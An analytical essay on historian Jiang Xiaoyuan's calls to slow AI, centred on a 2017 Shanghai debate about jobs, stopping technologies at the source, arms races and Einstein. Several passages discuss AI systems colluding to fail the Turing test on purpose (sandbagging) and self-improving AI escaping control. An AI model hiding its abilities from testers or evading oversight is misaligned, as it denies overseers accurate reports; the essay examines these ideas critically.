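# Jiang Xiaoyuan's calls to restrict and slow the development of AI

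## Jiang Xiaoyuan and his early warnings about AI

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science who has argued publicly since at least 2015 that artificial intelligence endangers humanity. He holds that people should not develop some technologies at all, which he calls stopping them at the source, instead of building them first and regulating their use later. In 2017 he headed the Institute of the History of Science and Scientific Culture at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and chaired the council of the city's society for the history of science and technology. Before turning to AI, he studied how science works as an institution and how people imagine it, and in his warnings he draws on films and short stories at least as much as on computer science.

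Chinese scholars had argued for years about scientism, roughly the belief that science is the best guide to everything and reliably does good. Xiao Xianjing (2002), in *概论科学主义与反科学主义* ("On Scientism and Anti-Scientism"), described one camp that wanted China to promote scientism because its science was still underdeveloped, and another that used the word as a term of abuse. Jiang sympathizes with the second camp. In a July 2017 debate in Shanghai, which the newspaper Wenhui Bao printed as *人工智能* (2017) ("Artificial Intelligence"), he accepted the label "technology pessimist". He said people used to think science and technology were boundlessly good, and now had to consider that they bring danger.

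His research on the journal *Nature* shows the same attitude. He told The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news outlet, that he and his colleague Mu Yunqiu (穆蕴秋) noticed the journal's peculiar connection with science fiction while studying the genre as part of the history of science. From 2013 they published a series of papers on *Nature*, which soon turned to the impact factor, a number Chinese universities use to rank journals and reward authors. In a February 2017 lecture, *我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We Can No Longer Kneel to the Impact Factor!"), Jiang (2017) explained how journals can raise it. The numerator counts citations to everything a journal printed in the previous two years, but the denominator counts only "citable" items, meaning scholarly papers. A journal can therefore print news, comment and fiction that attract citations without adding to the denominator. By his count, only 3 of *Nature*'s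 18 columns were citable, and the journal had halved the number of scholarly papers it published since 1975. The firm that issued the impact factors was a private company, despite its official-sounding name.

None of that concerns AI, but it shows Jiang's habit of looking for commercial interests and for the ways people manipulate a measure, where his colleagues saw a neutral scientific authority.

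Another of Jiang's views is harder to reconcile with his warnings. Taking questions after the July debate, he cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's book *The Grand Design*, from which he concluded that humans have had many pictures of the external world, that today's is not final, and that all of them are equally reasonable philosophically (Wenhui Bao, 2017). He added that people are free to speculate about the unknown, and that such speculation is neither right nor wrong. That would apply to his own warnings about AI, which are speculation about the unknown, yet he plainly thinks they are right.

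### The remarks of 2015

The fullest early statement of those warnings is a set of quotations in a feature that the newspaper Wenhui Bao published on 17 April 2015. The journal *Science and Technology Review* reprinted it in its special issue for that year's World Robot Conference as Liu Liyuan (2015), *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"). Liu begins with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers will overtake human intelligence in 2045, then quotes Jiang on the stages leading up to that point.

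Jiang divided AI into three levels by ability. Weak AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Strong AI would match a person across the whole range of intellectual work, and superhuman AI would exceed people across that range. (Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the thesis that a program could have a real mind.) He said the step from weak to strong might take decades. For the step from strong to superhuman, he cited other people's forecasts, ranging from two to thirty years, and reported general agreement that it would go very fast. He thought any loss of control would begin with strong AI and become complete with superhuman AI.

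The numbers only weakly support this. The first step is expected to take decades, and the longest forecast for the second is thirty years, so the second may take just as long. Jiang gives no reason for preferring the shorter forecasts. The claim about control is more interesting and does not depend on the exact figures. Liu takes the reasoning for it from Hawking, who argued that an AI equal to human intelligence could redesign itself at a growing pace, while slow biological evolution holds humans back. A system that can do any intellectual work can also improve AI. On this view, the last safe moment to intervene is before strong AI exists, and rules for finished systems come too late. Jiang's later talk of stopping technologies at the source makes most sense given this premise.

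The Fudan University ethicist Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Thesis of AI"), argues that the passage from narrow to general to superintelligent AI is not fully continuous, with breaks where, for instance, a tool becomes an agent. If he is right, nobody can predict when one stage will arrive from the speed of progress through the previous one. That would weaken any confident timetable, including reassuring ones. Jiang partly conceded the point in 2015, when he said that breakthroughs are unpredictable and might come soon.

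Jiang spent more effort rebutting the claim that a machine can never surpass its makers because it only imitates them. He answered that no theorem says a created thing cannot exceed its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. This removes an objection but does not show that machines will surpass humans, and he admitted that the AI of 2015 was still far from doing so. Liu also quotes people who doubted it ever would. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, held that a program learns only within the limits its programmers set, since software does not think for itself. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's own university, called the brain a complex, open system that constantly exchanges information with the outside world, and said that simulating all of it on a computer was still a very long way off. Liu adds that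 scientists could not yet explain the workings of a worm with 302 neurons, while a human brain has a hundred billion. Chen assumed that achieving general ability requires copying the brain. The language models that have since become competent across most intellectual work were developed differently, so the obstacle he described was real but did not prevent this progress.

Jiang illustrated his fear with a board-game program on his computer, which studied strong players' games over the internet. As it improved, his winning rate fell below 20 per cent. He then found a Ming dynasty line of play that the online databases lacked, and using it alone he raised his winning rate to 70 per cent. He said a programmer could fix this weakness by adding a rule that the program should learn from an opponent after repeated losses, but he would be frightened if a program produced such a rule by itself. He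 acknowledged that there was hardly any evidence of this.

As it stands, the anecdote weakens his case because it shows how brittle the program was. But his test is sensible because it separates improvement within a method from improvement of the method itself. AlphaGo, the Go program that made headlines a year later, passed the easier half of the test by improving within its method. It trained on games against itself, but it did so because its designers had written the rule that made it.

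He also suggested that AI systems planning a revolt would agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, so as not to alarm anyone. He repeated the idea in the 2017 debate. AI researchers now call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Jiang was right that a poor result proves little if the machine has a reason to fail. But his idea does not show that any machine has such a reason, and anyone who relies on it too heavily can dismiss every reassuring result. The same idea led Jiang to worry that people may not recognise the danger when it appears, and that it may be too late by the time the signs are obvious.

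### Science fiction as evidence

Jiang openly acknowledges that much of this comes from fiction. He called *Lucy*, a film about a woman whose mental powers suddenly multiply, an illustration of the passage from strong to superhuman AI. Isaac Asimov's robot stories gave him the idea that a human-sized robot can hold only so much computing machinery, which strictly limits its intelligence. He argued that the internet removes this limit because a connected robot can draw on machines elsewhere. He saw in the film *Eagle Eye* what might happen when a network gains access to cameras, and in the television series *Person of Interest* how an AI without a body could still act, by ordering products and having people assemble them.

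Jiang and Mu had just translated a selection of stories from Futures, the fiction section of *Nature*, into Chinese when Liu interviewed Jiang. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads' *Futures from Nature* page, the early stories were about 800 words each and were written by scientists and journalists as well as novelists. About ten of the translated stories dealt with AI, most of them with absurd endings and an undertone of worry. Jiang told Liu that Western science fiction seemed to have an unwritten rule that it should question what researchers at the frontier were doing and imagine bad results. Liu concluded from this that fear of AI was not groundless, which goes a step further than Jiang's quoted words.

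That conclusion does not follow, because if writers work under a convention that technology must turn out badly, the many stories in which it does are evidence of the convention. The film scholar Nie Xinru (2020), in *科幻亚类型“美国式科幻片”新论* ("A New Account of the American-Style Science-Fiction Film"), describes the same convention in cinema, where traditional science fiction takes the ominous consequences of technology as its core theme. Nie also identifies an American variety that blames the people in power rather than the technology, so what gets blamed also varies with the genre.

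The philosopher Xu Yingjin (2022), in *阐释的偏差* ("The Deviation of Hermeneutics"), makes a broader complaint about science-fiction film. He argues that films need characters who move an audience, but the inside of an AI system is mathematics, and audiences would not sit through an explanation of convolutional neural networks. Film-makers therefore give the machine a face and make it a person with a temperament and values. Xu argues that this leads to three false beliefs: that AI normally takes the form of a humanoid robot, that it has god's-eye knowledge with which it can oppress individuals, and that it converses and sympathises with ease. These beliefs give the public needless hopes and cause needless panic. He considers the alarm over autonomous weapons exaggerated because, he says, human commanders would still set the weapons' range and targets.

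Xu does not name Jiang, and Jiang has made no known reply. The complaint only partly applies to him. Jiang said that a dangerous AI need not take the shape of a robot, so he does not make the first error. The second fits him better, because the all-seeing network of *Eagle Eye* is the kind of thing Xu has in mind. Xu answers that great computing power is not knowledge of everything, and that a machine inherits the limits of what humans know. That is fair, but to do harm a system would need only an advantage over whoever was trying to stop it, not complete knowledge. Xu's argument about the third error is out of date. In August 2022 he wrote that existing technology could hardly produce a program that talks as freely as the one in the film *Her*. ChatGPT came out that November, and free conversation with a machine on almost any subject is now ordinary. His separate point, that a machine does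 not feel joy just because it recognises it, still stands.

A story can describe a route to harm that a reader had not considered, or undermine an assumption. *Person of Interest* undermines the assumption that a program without hands cannot act in the physical world. Once somebody states the point plainly, others can check it against real purchasing systems and factories. *Lucy* offers nothing similar to check, because a story about a human brain contains no information on how fast software could improve itself. No story can show how probable its events are or when to expect them, because its author chose the outcome. This matters for Jiang's case because justifying a halt to a technology requires either some idea of the odds or an argument that the possible loss is so great that the odds hardly matter, and fiction supplies neither.

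Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan and one of Jiang's opponents in the 2017 debate, also drew on films there, using *I, Robot* and *A.I.* to argue that researchers should stop short of human consciousness.

### China after AlphaGo

By then Jiang's audience had seen AI beat some of the world's best Go players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In January 2017 an online version called Master won 60 games in a row against Chinese and Korean professionals, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 at Wuzhen in eastern China. Go has great intellectual prestige in East Asia. Yu Hai, the Fudan sociologist who moderated the July debate, described the defeat as one in a series of blows to human self-regard that began with Copernicus.

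Chinese AI projects then raised about 20.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2017, 48.6 per cent more than in the whole of 2016, according to Huanqiu (环球网). Concern about jobs also grew, and early in the year Huanqiu's *人工智能会统治世界吗* ("Will AI Rule the World?") warned that self-driving cars threatened the jobs of China's 2.6 million taxi drivers. In a video address to a Beijing conference that spring, Hawking (2017), in *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's Latest Speech"), said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

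Zhu Yehua (2017) reported in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI Threaten Humanity? Two Poles of Opinion") that opinion had split into two poles by July. Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk were alarmed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee worried about a nearer-term risk, that AI would unbalance economies and shift power between countries. Chinese researchers mostly offered reassurance. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University called the recent advances a revolution only in weak AI, still a long way from strong AI. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described AI as a new tool that changes workers' roles without putting them out of work.

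Wei Hui gave the technical version of that reassurance in the lecture that opened the July event. He said Go suits computers because the board is regular and finite, the rules are explicit, and a great many past games are recorded in a standard format. Few problems in life are like that. He also reviewed the field's missed forecasts, including Turing's expectation that programs would pass his test by 2000 and a predicted chess victory that came some thirty years late. These misses are good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they are a poorer guide to whether something will happen at all. The chess victory did come, and when AlphaGo arrived, many specialists had thought a win at Go was still a decade away.

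## What he asked to restrict in the Shanghai debate of July 2017

The debate took place on 8 July 2017 in front of more than 300 people. It was the 112th session of the Wenhui Forum, Wenhui Bao's public lecture series, and the last in a set of talks on four "unknown frontiers": space, the poles, the deep sea and the internet. Wei Hui lectured first, on AI twenty years after the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Jiang, the moderator Yu Hai, and Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, then joined him on stage. The newspaper billed the discussion as two humanities scholars, Jiang and Yu, against two natural scientists. The sides were less clear than that, because Yu mostly asked questions, and Wei and Lin disagreed about whether anyone should build a conscious machine.

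Jiang made two requests, a narrow one about factory robots and local officials and a broad one to stop some technologies at the source. He tried to get from the first to the second with an argument about jobs that starts well but is weak by the end.

### Robots and jobs

When Yu asked for his verdict on AI in China, Jiang said the country led the world in using industrial robots, but that pushing them before society was ready would cause trouble later. He thought a robot was worth considering if it modernised the way a factory made its products. If the factory wanted it merely to save money, local governments should not encourage it, because the losses might outweigh the gains. The printed Chinese adds 甚至出台政策 ("even issue policies"), which can be read two ways. Jiang may have wanted policies against such robots, or he may have meant that officials should neither encourage them nor issue policies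 in their favour. On the milder reading, a factory could still buy them with its own money.

Applying Jiang's rule means distinguishing machines bought to modernise a factory from those bought to cut its wage bill. Si Lu, a personnel manager at a power-equipment firm, described a hard case from the audience, in the part of the event that Wenhui Bao (2017) printed a day later. The firm's solar-panel plant in Hangzhou had brought in robotic arms, and the workshop had gone from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, and the firm now wanted workers who could program and read equipment data. The same machines had therefore modernised the plant and cut its wage bill. Wei added another motive, which Jiang's rule does not cover. Factories around Wenzhou badly wanted automation because they ran short of workers when migrants went home for the Spring Festival.

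Almost the same distinction came up in March 2026 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan. According to Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's State Council (and a different person from Jiang Xiaoyuan), said that AI applications which "simply replace human labour", without improving services or sustainability, needed careful scrutiny, and that the market alone could not settle the matter. At the same forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called for clear red lines on how people may apply AI. Government advisers were now voicing at official conferences a worry that Jiang Xiaoyuan had raised as a self-described pessimist.

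Careful scrutiny has the same problem with mixed motives, but Jiang Xiaojuan's later proposals mostly avoid it. Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) reported that in June she raised the idea of an "AI substitution tax". In October she pointed out that Chinese firms get value-added tax refunds for buying equipment but have no comparably stable incentive to hire workers (Sina Finance's *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (2026), "Jiang Xiaojuan on AI's Effect on Employment"). Equalizing these incentives would change the relative costs for every factory without requiring officials to guess why a manager wanted a robot. This is probably the most workable version of what Jiang Xiaoyuan asked for in 2017.

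Jiang made this request because he feared mass unemployment. When the public worries about jobs, he said, AI experts give the standard answer that a new technology destroys old jobs and creates new ones. Yi Jianqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave roughly that answer the same month in Zhu Yehua's survey of opinion, saying that jobs would change form rather than vanish. But Jiang said the experts also claim that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs, and he asked whether the new jobs are part of that 90 per cent.

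He did not say who had given the figure. Kai-Fu Lee's well-known forecast was lower, at half of all jobs by 2027 (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). In his lecture, Wei credited Hawking with a forecast that machines would take half of 750 occupations within twenty years, but Wei doubted it.

The question depends less on the exact number than on what it counts. If it counts only occupations that exist today, new ones fall outside it by definition, and Jiang's question does not apply to them. If it describes the range of work that machines can do, most new jobs probably fall inside it too, unless there is a reason that new work suits people better than machines. In the past there was such a reason, since a power loom could not keep the mill's accounts. A system that can learn most kinds of work removes that reason. The standard answer therefore needs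 an extra premise, and Jiang was right to ask for it. *Smart tech seen under spotlight, but the real star is human* (Li, 2026) reports that Xue Lan expressed the same doubt at Boao, saying that new jobs might not emerge naturally this time because AI reaches into cognitive work.

Still, a machine's ability to do a job does not mean that employers will stop hiring people for it. Cheaper production can also create so much demand that employment grows. Jiang Xiaojuan gave the example of film and television. She said employment in traditional long-form production had fallen from 1.3 million to 700,000 as AI took over many steps, while short dramas had taken on more than a million people. Her figures are consistent with the experts' answer, but they do not show how many of the new jobs exist because of AI, and those jobs do not help a set builder who cannot write short dramas.

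Mass unemployment had not arrived by late 2026. In a panel discussion printed by Sina Finance, *2026外滩年会* (2026) ("The 2026 Bund Summit"), Mark Pearson of the OECD described a survey of 8,000 employers in 14 countries. Of those using AI, 11 per cent had reduced their staff, and only 9 per cent of that group gave AI as the reason, or about one in a hundred of the employers using AI. The labour economist Cai Fang said on the same panel that he saw no shock in the national statistics yet, but he expected that to change soon and already saw signs in recruitment, such as fewer openings for new programmers. In Caixin's interview *AI暂未带来就业率变化，但年轻人就业更难了* (2026) ("AI Has Not Yet Changed Employment Rates, but Young People Find It Harder to Get Work"), Zhang Dandan of Peking University likewise found that the loss of entry-level openings for the young mattered more than layoffs, and a survey of dismissals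 would miss most of that loss. These findings are evidence against predictions of a collapse by now, but they are weak evidence about the next ten years.

Jiang then took two more steps. He said widespread unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable, and that this could end with AI destroying humanity.

In his reply to Si Lu, Jiang gave some reason to expect this instability. He doubted that existing institutions and morals could bear it if most people did not work. Idle people might have unlimited time to accumulate grievances, though some say they would be comfortable or creative. This is plausible, but it does not justify "must", much less "irreversibly". About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and the country recovered. Jiang could answer that it recovered because the jobs came back, and that this time they will not. Even then, his argument treats losing work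 as the same as losing a livelihood, when what people do without work depends a good deal on whether they have an income, which governments can decide separately.

The last step is unsupported, because angry unemployed people do not give a machine a reason or the means to kill anyone. Jiang did not argue that a country in turmoil would supervise its AI badly, which might have filled the gap. It is also possible to expect mass unemployment without expecting machines to take over, as Lee did. He thought most people in some populous countries would lose their jobs, but that machines would not control humans for centuries, if ever, according to Huanqiu. Jiang's fear of extinction therefore has to rest on his other argument, about machines that outgrow their makers, and the jobs argument adds little to it.

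### Stopping at the source and the tiger

Lin replied that human extinction was not certain, because there was a 50 per cent chance that we would wipe out AI and a 50 per cent chance that it would wipe us out. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop AI now. He said that people call science a double-edged sword, but that the harmful edge was outgrowing the other, so some technologies had to be stopped at the source.

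If Lin meant the 50 per cent figure seriously, Jiang's retort is very hard to answer, because almost no benefit from a technology would justify a 50 per cent risk of human extinction. Lin probably did not mean it. He later told a reporter in the audience that humanity had survived weapons of mass destruction so far and was unlikely to destroy itself, since earlier extinctions had come from changes in the environment. That is weak reassurance, because no earlier species could build such weapons, and every living species has survived so far. But Jiang's retort still relied on a figure that Lin probably did not believe, and Jiang offered no estimate of his own.

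Jiang also did not say which technologies he wanted to restrict, who would decide, or by what test. AI was presumably one of them, since Yu quoted him as having said that humanity was playing with two especially dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. Yet when Lin objected that rival countries would carry on anyway, Jiang softened his position on AI in particular.

Jiang was more persuasive on the order in which people should do things. Wei had shown a slide saying that nobody could be convicted under the law when a driverless car caused an accident. Jiang asked what Wei could do about such harms now that he had seen them. Wei said that understanding of the harms was still shallow, so researchers would keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem with that. Wei agreed that there was one and gave an example. A car's camera can mistake other red and green things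 for traffic lights, so a designer might instead put every junction's signal online for the car to check. Anyone who hacked the site could then cause crashes, but Wei said the designer would try it anyway because nobody had tried it before.

Jiang brought up the Chinese idiom he had long used to describe AI, about raising a tiger and inviting disaster. He said people trust to luck and tell themselves that the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He asked whether it would be more reasonable to think through the dangers before deciding whether to raise it. Wei replied that as long as risks were small or still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically challenging or feasible.

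The tiger comparison works much better as a claim about the burden of proof than as a description of AI. As a description, it assumes the point in dispute, because everybody knows what a tiger cub grows into but people disagree over whether AI is like a tiger. By Wei's account, researchers carry on until somebody demonstrates a serious danger. Jiang wanted AI developers to show that they could live with the result before they started. His reason is that an owner can deal with a cub easily, but loses that option by waiting for proof.

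Early in a technology's development, nobody knows enough to satisfy such a demand, and a strict version would have stopped the ordinary car along with the driverless one. So the rule makes sense only where the possible loss is enormous and hard to reverse. Jiang thinks AI is such a case, and a reader who disagrees will find the tiger comparison unconvincing. But Wei's reply is weak whatever one thinks of AI. He had just said that understanding of the harms was shallow, so he was in no position to say that they were small.

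Wei's confidence rested partly on what computers could not do in 2017, and most of his examples no longer hold. He said a computer would break down if asked in ordinary words to solve an old school puzzle, which gives 10 heads and 30 legs in a cage of chickens and rabbits and asks how many there are of each (the answer is five). He mentioned a program that had scored 105 marks in that June's university entrance examination in mathematics, and said it lost the other marks on questions set in prose. He also said image search could find photographs of Shanghai's Oriental Pearl Tower but failed when given a sketch of it. Language models now routinely solve such puzzles and school examination questions, and those that take images can recognise a landmark from a drawing. At Jiang's university, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a fourteen-chapter introduction to AI on 2 September 2026, the day of the model's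 public release, and a professor of computer science reviewed it (Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026)).

Wei's example of the egg box has held up better. He said that a person faced with an unfamiliar package of eggs thinks of several ways to get them out and picks the one least likely to break any. A language model can now discuss this problem sensibly, but removing the eggs with a robot's hands is harder. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, but said they still needed a better grasp of physical common sense (Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), "A 70-Minute Conversation with Huang Tiejun").

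Wei had also expected progress to come from brain-inspired computing, which copies the brain's mechanisms, and complained that deep learning resembled the brain only loosely. But deep learning overcame his examples of what AI could not do. This shows that an expert's list of AI's limits is a poor guide to how long they will last, though it does not show that AI will harm people.

### A limit at consciousness

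Wei made the only proposal for a law that day. After Yu mentioned that cloning research works within ethical limits, Wei called the legislation on cloning a good model and asked whether AI should have something similar. He said that brain-inspired computing had moved from imitating calculation to imitating reasoning and memory, and that researchers might have to brake once it reached human consciousness. He then called consciousness a line that research must not touch. Lin disagreed. He thought conscious robots would be a very important direction for the field and that many countries would certainly put large resources into them.

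Wei's proposal is more definite than Jiang's because it names a stopping point, consciousness, but nobody could tell when a laboratory had reached it. Wei acknowledged this difficulty to the audience when he listed consciousness among four unsolved basic problems of science and doubted that the usual method of taking things apart could explain it. By 2026 the line was no easier to find. Huang said that consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared, but that AI already behaved in ways resembling it. A law based on behaviour might already apply, while one based on inner experience could not be enforced. The line also does not match the danger very closely. Huang called self-improving AI feasible but not controllable, and a system could improve itself without feeling anything.

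Right after Wei's proposal, Jiang raised a different objection, repeating his idea from 2015 that AI systems with bad intentions might agree to fail the Turing test on purpose. The Turing test reveals little about consciousness, so this does not fully answer Wei's point. It does matter for any law that tells researchers to stop when a machine passes a given test, because such a law gives a machine that wants the research to continue a reason to fail. Regulators could still learn something from a pass, but they could not safely treat a failure as permission to go on.

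This problem can be partly avoided. Testers can examine many successive systems, on the assumption that the early ones will be too clumsy to hide what they can do. A law can also set limits based on something the machine does not control, such as how much computing power its developers used. Stopping development at the source is the extreme version, because it does not wait for a test result. Jiang did not make this argument on stage, but it supports his position better than the one about unemployment. In conversation, at least, the secret agreement never came about. Companies trained their systems to talk as well as they could and marketed them on that ability.

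Zhou Meijiang, who worked for an aerospace company, asked from the floor whether humans and machines might evolve together instead of opposing each other. Jiang objected to this idea too. He answered that some people say merging with machines will turn us into gods, but once we are joined to them, someone could manipulate our thoughts. Our sense of who we are rests on memory, he argued, and implanted memories are among the first things that advocates of merging discuss. With such memories, we might no longer know who we were. He concluded that merging might be only a gentle way of being eliminated.

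The answer widens what Jiang means by the destruction of humanity, since on this view humanity could be destroyed while everyone is still alive. It is persuasive about implanted memories, particularly if someone else chooses them. It is much less persuasive about an implant that restores a deaf person's hearing, which also joins human and machine but does not alter the patient's memories.

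## Whether a country can afford to fall behind

Lin Longnian's main objection to stopping a technology at its source was that other countries would carry on. He told Jiang that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still speed up their research. He argued that a country whose science and technology stopped developing would either be "backward and beaten", as China had been a hundred years before, or be wiped out.

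The phrase (落后挨打) comes from a saying, familiar to anyone who went to school in China, that whoever falls behind gets beaten. It sums up the decades after 1839. Britain defeated the Qing empire with steamships and guns in the First Opium War, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace in 1860, Japan took Taiwan in 1895, and the armies of eight foreign powers occupied Beijing in 1900. Stalin used almost the same words in 1931 to justify the Soviet Union's rapid industrialisation. Lin could make his case in a sentence because a Chinese audience knows this history.

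The history supports a narrower lesson than Lin's, though. When Japan beat China at sea in 1894, the Chinese fleet had two German-built battleships heavier than any Japanese ship. Historians usually blame poor training, bad ammunition and divided command for the defeat, so having the technology was not enough. Lin also answered a broader claim than Jiang's. Jiang wanted to stop some technologies, while Lin described what happens to a country where science as a whole stops. His reply works only if doing without AI is nearly as bad as doing without science, which may be true, but he did not argue for it.

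China was not far behind in 2017 either. Earlier in the discussion, which Wenhui Bao printed in full, Wei Hui ranked the country slightly below the United States in AI research and well above everyone else. He mentioned that the organisers of an American AI conference had moved it by a week because it clashed with the Chinese New Year. But he and Lin both complained that China published many papers and did little original work. Lin wanted China to lead the next wave of AI. He admired the American defence research agency DARPA, which began funding brain-like computers in 2008 and got a working chip from IBM six years later. By that standard even a country that follows closely is behind, so it is hard to see when a country worried about falling behind could ever slow down.

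Governments reasoned similarly, and China and the United States could each cite the other as a reason to hurry. The economist Xu Chenggang (2018), in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("AI, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions"), dates the Chinese State Council's national plan for AI to 8 July 2017, the day of the debate, and quotes Vladimir Putin's remark in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Allen warned that the United States might lose the race to China unless it found new funding and a strategy.

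### Jiang's concession

Jiang accepted Lin's premise, saying, "Indeed, if we don't do it, others will." He said Einstein had promoted the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was studying such a bomb and would threaten the free world. Late in life, however, Einstein signed a declaration demanding a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. Jiang said Einstein had come to see the bomb as evil in itself, something people had made at the time because they had no choice.

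This also answered a second point of Lin's. Lin had said that his own brain research was evil by Jiang's standards, since it killed animals, and he accepted the description. He defended the work because knowledge of the brain can help patients. Jiang defended the bomb on the grounds that circumstances forced it on people, without claiming that its benefits outweighed its harm. Someone who accepts a technology for Jiang's reason should want to give it up when the circumstances change, whereas Lin's reason holds for as long as the benefits do.

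Jiang then turned to his new book, *今天让科学做什么* ("What Should We Have Science Do Today"), which sorts science and technology into four types. He described only two of them on stage. The first is controversial things that nobody needs to do, and the second is controversial things that people now have no choice but to do. He put AI in the second. The other two may be uncontroversial things that are needed and uncontroversial things that are not, but that is a guess based on the two he described.

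The classification partly settles which technologies Jiang wanted to stop at the source. The obvious candidates are the controversial ones that nobody needs, and by his own account AI was not among them. It is therefore wrong to say that he simply demanded an end to AI research in 2017. The scheme's weakness is that whether a technology is necessary depends on what other people do. A weapon is unnecessary while no country is building it, but becomes necessary once a rival starts. Any government that wants a dangerous technology can therefore reclassify it as necessary by claiming that other countries are developing it. Jiang gave no test for whether such a claim is honest.

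His example was military AI. He said that Americans were keenest on this, and that it resembled the development of the atomic bomb. He concluded that if China developed military AI, it should do so with the mentality it had during Two Bombs, One Satellite. That state programme produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970, along with missiles to carry the weapons. Jiang was speaking conditionally, not urging China to build military AI.

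He did not explain what that attitude was. In China the programme usually stands for patriotism and self-reliance, and historians of science still draw similar lessons from it. In *战略必争领域的“非对称”赶超* ("Asymmetric Catch-up in Strategic Battlefields"), Jiao Zhengshan and Sun Lie (2025) review the disputes over the programme and conclude that "asymmetric" catching up, roughly concentrating on a few decisive things instead of matching a rival everywhere, was important for China's independence. Jiang may have meant something similar, but he more likely meant reluctance, because he had just called the bomb an evil that people built for lack of a choice. This reading fits well with the Chinese government's statement after the 1964 test, in which it said that China had been forced to develop nuclear weapons, promised never to use them first, and proposed a world summit to discuss abolishing them. Applied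 to AI, this attitude would mean building what rivals build while pressing for everyone to stop.

The programme also weakens Lin's argument. China now has nuclear missiles, which the Qing empire did not, so a foreign army is unlikely to occupy Beijing even if Chinese language models are a year behind. AI could change this if it helped an enemy find missile launchers and submarines or disable the systems that command them. The fear of falling behind would then be reasonable again, but only for a few military uses, and it would not justify racing to develop every kind of AI.

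This matters because the bomb is a poor comparison for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to enabling technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine, which are useful almost everywhere, rather than to a specific weapon. A country can have a modern economy without a bomb but could hardly have one without electricity, so if the comparison holds, a country that gave up AI altogether would lose more than Jiang's example suggests. But a government can ban particular uses of electricity and keep the rest, so Jiang's four types would be more useful if he applied them to one use of AI at a time. He already comes close to this when he questions cost-cutting factory robots.

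The concession did not end his opposition. He later asked Wei whether people should think through the dangers before deciding to raise the tiger, which would be a strange question if he thought there was no choice. He may have meant "now" literally, so that AI was unavoidable in 2017 but might not stay so, or he may have accepted only the military part. It is unclear whether he later moved from reluctant acceptance to outright rejection. No later statement of his about falling behind or an AI arms race has come to light, though one may well exist.

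### Einstein in 1939 and 1955

Jiang's account of Einstein is broadly right but gets an important detail wrong. Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, but the physicist Leo Szilard prepared it, as *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* notes. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, a Forbes opinion piece, Posner describes the letter as encouraging the American government to develop nuclear weapons before Germany did. The letter is more cautious. It said that a chain reaction in uranium would probably be possible soon and that very powerful bombs might follow. It asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help find money for experiments. Its only reports about Germany were that the country had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that a Berlin institute was repeating American work; it did not say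 that Germany was building a bomb.

Germany never came close to having an atomic bomb. In 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began in earnest, its army gave up on making one in time for the war. The Americans did not know that their rival had largely dropped out. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944, he left the project, while nearly all his colleagues stayed. Einstein said after the war that he would not have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail. Jiang chose this case to show that people sometimes have no choice, but the people involved had more choice than they thought. The 1939 letter was not foolish, since nobody could rule out a German bomb then. But "others will do it" is a prediction, and people ought to keep checking whether it still holds.

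The declaration Jiang had in mind was almost certainly the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote and Einstein signed a few days before his death in April 1955. Jiang said that it demanded a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, but the manifesto argued that such a ban would not hold. Whatever governments promised in peacetime, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs once war broke out, because a side that made them would defeat a side that did not. The signatories therefore accepted Lin's argument. They thought that an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would do some good, mainly by reducing suspicion between East and West, but they urged governments to settle their disputes without war. Jiang could have replied to Lin that if the falling-behind argument is correct, the remedy is to address the rivalry, because rules about the weapon will fail as long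 as the rivalry lasts.

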